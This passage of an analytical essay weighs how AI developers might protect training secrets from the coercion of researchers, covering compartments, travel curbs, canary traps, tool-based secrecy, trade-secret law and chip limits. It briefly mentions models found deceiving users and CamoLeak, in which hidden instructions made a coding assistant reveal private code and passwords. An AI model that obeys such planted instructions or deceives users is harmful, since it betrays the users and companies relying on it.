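| Two-month secret, 10% slowdown | 1.2 months | 0.7 months | Loss of 0.5 months |
| Two-month secret, 3% slowdown | 0.4 months | 0.7 months | Gain of 0.3 months |
| Four-month secret, 10% slowdown, leaks ten times rarer | 1.2 months | 0.2 months | Loss of 1.0 month |

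If simple need-to-know sharing reduced risk by the same amount but slowed research by 3%, as in the third case, it would be worthwhile even for a short-lived secret. A company might therefore begin with it.

If each person who knows a method has a 0.5% chance of disclosing it in a year, cutting the number who know it from 138 to 32 lowers the chance of a leak that year from 50% to 15%. At a rate of 0.05%, which may be more realistic for coercion, the same cut lowers the chance only from 6.7% to 1.6%. But dividing knowledge also reduces leaks through gossip and job changes, which are far more common than leaks through coercion. A developer might therefore justify dividing knowledge by the ordinary leaks it prevents, and get the protection against coercion without slowing research any further.

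The example treats a month of the developer's own progress as equal to a month gained by a rival, which is not always right. A slowdown helps every competitor, while a coerced disclosure helps only the coercer and whoever it shares the secret with. A company with five close rivals at home may therefore care more about the slowdown than a government worried about one foreign state. The example also assumes that losing the secret gives up the whole four months. If the secret accounts for only half of the developer's advantage, losing it gives up only about two months, and compartments are worthwhile only if they protect the other half too.

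### What safety staff and outside evaluators can see

Compartments can also slow safety research. A safety researcher who finds that a model deceives its users may need to know which tasks it was trained on and what the developer rewarded. If the training team's compartment excludes the safety team, the researcher can't trace the cause of the deception. Managers can also use secrecy as a respectable reason to withhold something embarrassing. British officials who came to the United States in late 1942 found that the Americans used compartmentalization as an excuse for keeping information from them.

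Rules on sensitive information can conflict with safety work, as OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers in early October 2026 shows. Information Age's *OpenAI researchers fired after sharing ‘sensitive’ safety data* (2026) names them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken the trust essential to its work. Information Age cites a BBC report that the information included an outside organisation's analysis of OpenAI's models.

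The three researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how Korbak communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

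The public record does not show who is right, and the dispute was not about compartments as such. But a company that divides its knowledge more finely creates more rules about who may tell what to whom. Safety staff who work with outsiders are especially likely to break one of them, and if they expect to be fired for a mistake, they may share less than the rules allow.

Developers have tried to give outsiders access without giving up control of their secrets. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI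 can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Redactions can protect a training method but can also leave readers unable to judge the evidence for a conclusion.

Every evaluator who learns a method is another person someone could coerce. If six evaluators joined 20 employees who knew a secret, and each person had a 0.5% chance of disclosing it in a year, the chance of a leak would rise from 9.5% to 12.2%. Evaluators can do many checks, such as testing whether a model deceives people or reading its logs, without learning the training recipe. When the recipe does matter, a developer could assign each compartment a safety researcher who reports problems, but not techniques, to the others. That would avoid creating a safety team that knows every secret, but a danger that arises only when two methods are combined could go unnoticed.

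## Defences other than dividing knowledge

Even with strict compartments, the people who develop a method know all of it, and so may the leaders who plan large training runs. An AI developer can try to keep coercers away from these people so that no one can force them to talk. It can run a method in software that researchers use without reading, so that they don't hold the method in memory. It can also arrange for a disclosed method to be false, outdated or widely known, so that the disclosure helps the recipient less.

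### Travel, relationships and living on site

At ISL4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would have a company approve foreign trips in advance and allow remote access only from a few fixed offices. At ISL5, the company could ban some trips, would end remote work on insights, and might require staff to live at or next to the facility. Researchers still remember the secrets under these rules, but they spend less time in places where a stranger could corner them or a foreign police force could arrest them.

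Travel limits work best against arrest. A government can detain a visitor at its airport and question them for days, but it can't do that to a researcher who stays in California. It can still message the researcher or visit their parents. If the parents live within its reach, a travel ban leaves the government's strongest threat in place and stops the researcher from seeing them.

The rule is therefore hardest on people with family abroad, who are often the easiest for a foreign state to threaten. Some will break it to attend a funeral or visit a sick relative. A secret trip gives an adversary new leverage over the researcher, as do the small improper favours that adversaries arrange for that purpose. Staff have less reason to hide family visits if the company readily approves them and talks to the researcher before and after each one.

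RAND's ISL4 also requires staff with access to the most sensitive insights to report any relationship that could expose them to coercion. This weakens blackmail that depends on the employer not knowing. It can't stop a threat to hurt a relative, but it helps the company identify which employees might receive one. Staff will report honestly only if doing so is safe. If those who report usually lose access to interesting work, staff will keep quiet, and the company will learn only about its most candid employees, who may not be the most vulnerable.

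The record is also worth stealing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention the breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, which began with credentials stolen from a subcontractor. The hackers took background-check records on about 21.5 million people. Officials had collected much of that information to find out who might be open to pressure, and a foreign intelligence service could use it for the same purpose.

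Another ISL4 measure looks for signs that coercion is already happening. A security team would combine building-entry logs, trips to high-risk places, unusual meetings and the content of messages, and investigate anyone whose behaviour changed sharply. This could catch a spoken leak that file monitoring would miss, but false alarms would be a serious problem. Suppose two of 400 researchers are coerced in a year, and the system flags 80% of coerced people and 5% of everyone else. It would flag about 20 innocent people and one or two victims. If coercion were a tenth as common, fewer than one alarm in 100 would be correct. Innocent people would have to explain private matters, such as a divorce, an illness or a job interview, to a security officer.

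At ISL5, RAND would restrict certain insights to staff cleared by a single country, such as cleared US persons, with no routine sharing with foreign nationals. This would exclude the many researchers at American AI companies who are foreign nationals, however trustworthy they are. Nationality is also a poor guide to who can be coerced. A Canadian whose whole family lives in Toronto would lose access, while an American citizen with parents in Shanghai might keep it. A clearance investigation would probably examine the American's family ties, but the parents would still be in Shanghai. Excluding eight foreign nationals from a 20-person team would leave a coercer fewer people to target, but the company would have to replace the experience of those eight.

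### China's limits on travel by AI researchers

China has gone further than any American developer in restricting its researchers' travel. At the end of February 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. The Journal's sources said officials feared that travellers would reveal confidential information about China's progress, and that the US might detain an executive as a bargaining chip, as they believed had happened when Canada detained a Huawei executive at Washington's request (Timsina 2025, *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns*). Executives who travelled anyway had to report their plans beforehand and tell officials afterwards what they had done and whom they had met.

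By 2026 the advice had become a requirement for some people. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* describes employers asking top researchers to hand in their passports, a practice that started at DeepSeek. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* reported in May 2026 that leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba, needed official approval to go abroad. Gulf News' *China imposes travel limits on AI workers at private firms* says officials choose people for their strategic value rather than their seniority or employer.

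In late September Bloomberg reported that the approval rule now covered the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips. 黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？*, notes that this was not a total ban and that it was unclear whether it applied to every restricted person's family. Keeping a family at home makes it harder for another country to detain them, and gives a researcher who travels a strong reason to come back. The anonymous accounts don't show which purpose matters more to Beijing. But one reported source of official concern was Meta's $2 billion purchase of the Chinese company Manus, which China made Meta undo. That suggests officials worry at least as much about researchers leaving willingly as about anyone threatening them.

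A separate regulation took effect on 15 September 2026. The Shanghai government's *China issues new regulation on exit-entry administration* (2026) says that officials may stop people from leaving China for breaking export-control or technology-trade rules in ways that may threaten industrial or technological security. The lawyers Song and Guan (2026) stress that officials can't use this power against someone merely because of their occupation or employer. The approval system for AI researchers, which singles people out for what they know, must therefore have a different basis.

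Song and Guan also advise companies to consider whether a spoken conversation could count as a cross-border transfer of controlled technology. If it could, a researcher might break the law by explaining a method from memory at a foreign conference. The rule gives officials wide discretion. In The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), the political scientist Chong Ja Ian says that outsiders will learn how China uses this power only once there are cases. By 6 November, the Japanese company TIMEWELL (2026) had found no reported cases and no rules for carrying out the ban.

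No published evidence shows whether these limits have prevented a leak. They will probably lead ambitious specialists to leave China early in their careers, before officials consider them important enough to restrict. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) describes this risk. These specialists would take fewer secrets with them, but China would lose all their later work. An American developer that tried to collect passports would probably lose staff much faster, because staff could join a competitor.

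### Hiding who knows what

An official list of researchers who need permission to travel would show a foreign intelligence service whom to approach. Developers have published similar information themselves. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 credited contributors by task, including a group responsible for "training run babysitting". Those people had the hands-on experience that a recipient would find hard to get from a document.

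A company can make it harder to find the right person to coerce by leaving individual names off technical papers, keeping job titles vague and giving projects codenames. RAND's ISL3 requires codewords that reveal nothing about the work, and treats the list matching codewords to projects as sensitive. At ISL4 the company also reviews publications and advises staff on what they post online.

Suppose 20 of a company's 2,000 employees know a method. A coercer choosing at random would have to approach about 95 people, on average, to find one of them. If one in five people reported being approached, the company would almost certainly get a report before the coercer found someone who knew the method. But a coercer wouldn't choose at random. If old papers, conference talks and professional profiles narrowed the search to 60 people, including all 20 who knew the method, the coercer would need about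 three approaches on average, with roughly an even chance that nobody reported any of them. A friendly conversation at a conference could narrow the search further before anyone made a threat.

Concealing who worked on a method works better for a new hire than for a well-known researcher, whose past publications are already public. Former colleagues will also remember who worked on what. Concealment can also hurt researchers' careers, because someone whose best results don't carry their name may find it harder to get their next job. The company could give them private references, but these would have to be vague about the method.

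### False variants of a recipe

RAND's canary traps use slightly altered training recipes or settings, so that a version found outside the company points to whoever received it. Unlike a hidden mark in a file, a false detail can survive when a reader describes the document aloud, because they remember it as part of the method.

To tell 20 people apart, a company needs at least five details that each have two versions, which gives 32 combinations. A researcher with a 90% chance of remembering each detail correctly will get all five right only 59% of the time, and a single mistake could point to an innocent colleague. With nine details, chosen so that it could correct any one mistake, the company would identify the right person about 77% of the time, but it would have to plant more false information in its documents.

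The details that make the best traps are often the ones staff most need to have right. Changing the fourth digit of a learning rate would do no harm to the company's work, but hardly anyone would recall it. Changing the order of two training stages would be much more memorable, but also much more likely to ruin an experiment if a colleague believed it.

Software can reduce this conflict. If a program fills in the correct settings when a training job starts, a researcher who has read a document with false settings can still run the job successfully. But the document can still mislead their reasoning. They might attribute a failure to a setting that the run never used, or design the next experiment around it. Two people comparing notes could also discover that their documents differ, and might then distrust the company's correct documents too.

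The company also can't trace a leak until it sees the leaked version. A foreign state has no reason to publish what it obtained, so a canary would mostly catch careless recipients and leaks to the press. Against a state, a false variant is more useful for misleading the recipient than for finding the source. Cheap tests are least likely to expose false claims about methods that work only at full scale, or false reports that a good idea failed.

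Giving researchers false technical details to mislead a coercer may endanger them. Someone who honestly repeats a false recipe may sound convincing at first, but if the method doesn't work, the coercer may conclude that they lied and carry out the threat. Staff would also have good reason to resent an employer that gave them false information without warning them. If the employer did warn them, a coercer could ask which details they doubted.

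### Moving methods from people into machines

A researcher can't reveal a method that they have only used through a tool. For example, a developer with a program that selects good training data could let researchers submit web pages and receive the selected ones back, without letting them read the program. Under threat, a researcher could say that the program exists, what goes in, what comes out and how much it helps, but not how it works.

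Hiding a method inside a tool protects complicated methods better than short, simple ones, which are also the easiest to remember. If a tool recommended how much data to use for a model of a given size, a user could find the compute-optimal ratio after one or two requests by dividing the amount of data by the model size. A data filter with thousands of learned rules would be much harder to reconstruct from its results.

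Researchers who can't see inside a tool can't improve it or find its faults. If a filter wrongly removed most medical text, its users might notice only that the model was poor at medicine. The filter's developers would have to investigate, so the company would still need some people who know how it works, although fewer people would be worth coercing.

AI agents could reduce that need further by doing the research themselves. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI reported that in October its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. Researchers learn to recognise a failing run partly by watching many runs, so if agents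 monitor the runs instead, fewer people will acquire that skill.

These figures don't show that fewer people know OpenAI's methods. Someone still has to choose the tasks and read the results, and a researcher who directs many agents may learn more than one who runs every experiment personally. Suppose a company replaces five compartments of 20 people with 20 supervisors who see everything the agents do. If each person has a 0.5% chance of disclosing what they know in a year, the chance that anything leaks falls from 39% to 10%. But the chance that the whole method leaks rises from about eight in a million to 10%, because any one supervisor could reveal it. To automate without this risk, the company would have to divide the agents' results among the supervisors too.

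The agents would hold far more information than any person. An attacker can't coerce an agent by threatening its family, but might trick it or steal its files. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite CamoLeak, a flaw researchers demonstrated in 2025 that let attackers use hidden instructions to make GitHub's coding assistant reveal source code and passwords from private projects. They also point out that a model's weights can reveal some of the methods used to make it. If an agent had learned the company's research during training, its weights would be more valuable to a thief.

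Methods written in an agent's files would be harder to contain than weights. If outgoing traffic were capped tightly enough to delay the theft of weights for years, a 15-kilobyte description of a recipe could still get out in about a second. The company would therefore have to control which files each person and agent could open and which questions they could ask, and keep a record of both.

Whether moving methods from researchers' memories into AI agents is a good trade depends on how well the company can secure its computers. If it can limit what each agent reads and answers, it gains controls that it could never apply to a researcher's memory. Otherwise, one successful attack on an agent could reveal more than coercing a dozen researchers would. Fewer people would also understand the methods well enough to notice when the agents' research is wrong or unsafe.

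### What trade-secret law can reach

American courts have protected trade secrets that people carry in memory. In 1999 the Supreme Court of Washington state ruled that former insurance agents' use of a confidential customer list could be unlawful even if they had memorised it. Ohio's Supreme Court reached a similar conclusion in 2008. The official comment on the model law that most states have adopted also extends protection to negative knowledge, such as expensive research showing that a process won't work. The law doesn't protect an employee's general skill, so it would probably cover an unpublished training schedule but not the judgement to recognise a failing training run.

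A former employer may find it hard to prove that someone used a remembered secret. Some courts have therefore accepted the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, which lets a judge bar someone from a new job they could hardly do without using the old employer's secrets. The best-known case is *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995). William Redmond knew PepsiCo's plans for its sports drinks and was moving to Quaker, which owned Gatorade. A federal appeals court upheld an order that kept him out of the new job for about five months. The judges reasoned that he would use PepsiCo's secrets unless he had an "uncanny ability to compartmentalize information".

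California, where many frontier developers are based, takes the opposite approach. Its courts reject inevitable disclosure, and its law voids nearly all non-compete agreements. The federal trade-secret law of 2016 also forbids judges to restrict someone's employment merely because of what they know. A researcher can therefore leave one Californian AI company and immediately join another, provided they don't use or reveal the first company's secrets.

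In Britain an employer can put a departing employee on "garden leave", a paid notice period during which they stay away from work and can't join a competitor. Courts can also enforce reasonable non-compete terms. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had placed some British staff under such restrictions for up to a year. The typical secret would lose its value within six months, so a wait that long could let remembered knowledge go out of date, which file controls can't do. But six months of leave for someone paid $1 million a year costs $500,000, and the researcher produces nothing meanwhile.

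These rules restrain employers because employers hire in public and have money that a court can take. A foreign intelligence service only needs the researcher to talk, not to start a new job. Foreign states are largely immune from civil suits in American courts, and their officers can stay out of reach. Someone on garden leave may be easier to coerce, since they still know recent secrets but no longer see colleagues or security staff every day.

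The law has more influence over a company that receives a stolen method and wants to sell abroad. In 2011 an American appeals court upheld a ban on importing railway wheels that a Chinese company had made with trade secrets misappropriated in China. But in 2015 the same court decided that the trade commission that issues these bans has no power over purely digital imports. A foreign developer could therefore offer an AI model over the internet without facing such a ban, though an American company could still try to sue it.

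Criminal law may also discourage a coerced researcher from going to the police. A researcher who knowingly gives a trade secret to a foreign government can face up to 15 years in prison, and American courts usually accept duress as a defence only when someone faces imminent death or serious injury. Someone who gave up a secret because their parents were threatened with arrest might fear that reporting the threat would amount to confessing. Federal law protects a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected crime, but this protection does not cover an earlier disclosure to the coercer. A company therefore has good reason to tell its staff about the rule before anyone threatens them.

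### Lowering the value of a disclosure

Most training methods require chips, so limiting a recipient's chip supply reduces what it can do with a stolen method. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, although it has changed the rules several times. Unlike the other defences, limiting chips can help after a researcher has talked. It requires nothing from the researcher, but it costs chipmakers sales and depends on governments preventing smuggling.

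Chip limits can also make secrets more tempting to steal. Suppose a stolen recipe makes training three times as efficient. A rival whose chips and methods are improving at the frontier rate increases its effective compute about 15-fold a year, so the recipe saves it about five months. A rival that can't get any more chips improves only through better methods, at about threefold a year, so the same recipe saves it a full year. The limits still leave that rival further behind, but they give it a stronger motive to coerce someone who knows the recipe.

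Limits on chips do little to protect methods that need few of them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that fine-tuning and prompting techniques could let small teams, or even individuals, improve publicly available models without training one from scratch. A criminal group without enough chips to use a pretraining secret might still be able to use one of these techniques.

A developer can also try to replace its methods before a recipient can use them. Suppose engineers need five months to build a working method from an account given under coercion, and the disclosure comes at a random point in the method's life. If the developer replaces the method once a year, the recipient can use it for an average of about two months before it is replaced. If the developer replaces it every six months, the average falls to less than three days.

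An outdated method may still be better than the recipient's own, and a researcher who remains at the company can be forced to describe its replacement. Replacing methods quickly therefore helps most against a single interrogation or the coercion of a former employee. A company also can't schedule discoveries. It would already be trying to make them faster, and several of the other defences would slow its research.

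Publishing a method removes any reason to coerce someone for it, but gives it to every rival at once. Suppose a secret would otherwise last four months, and there is a 5% chance that a state will obtain it by coercion at the start. The developer would lose an expected 0.2 months of its lead over that state by keeping the method secret, and four months of its lead over every rival by publishing immediately. The risk of coercion alone would rarely justify publishing. If a product launch will let rivals work out the method within two weeks, however, publishing gives up only half a month of lead, and the developer can stop spending to protect the method.

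A company deciding what to publish must also judge what others could do with it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no general position on which insights companies should share, but they distinguish a technique that improves medical reasoning from one that makes weapons of mass destruction easier to develop. A company might publish the medical technique if it is about to leak anyway. Keeping the dangerous one secret for even a few more weeks could be worthwhile, because publication would give it to people who could never have coerced a researcher.
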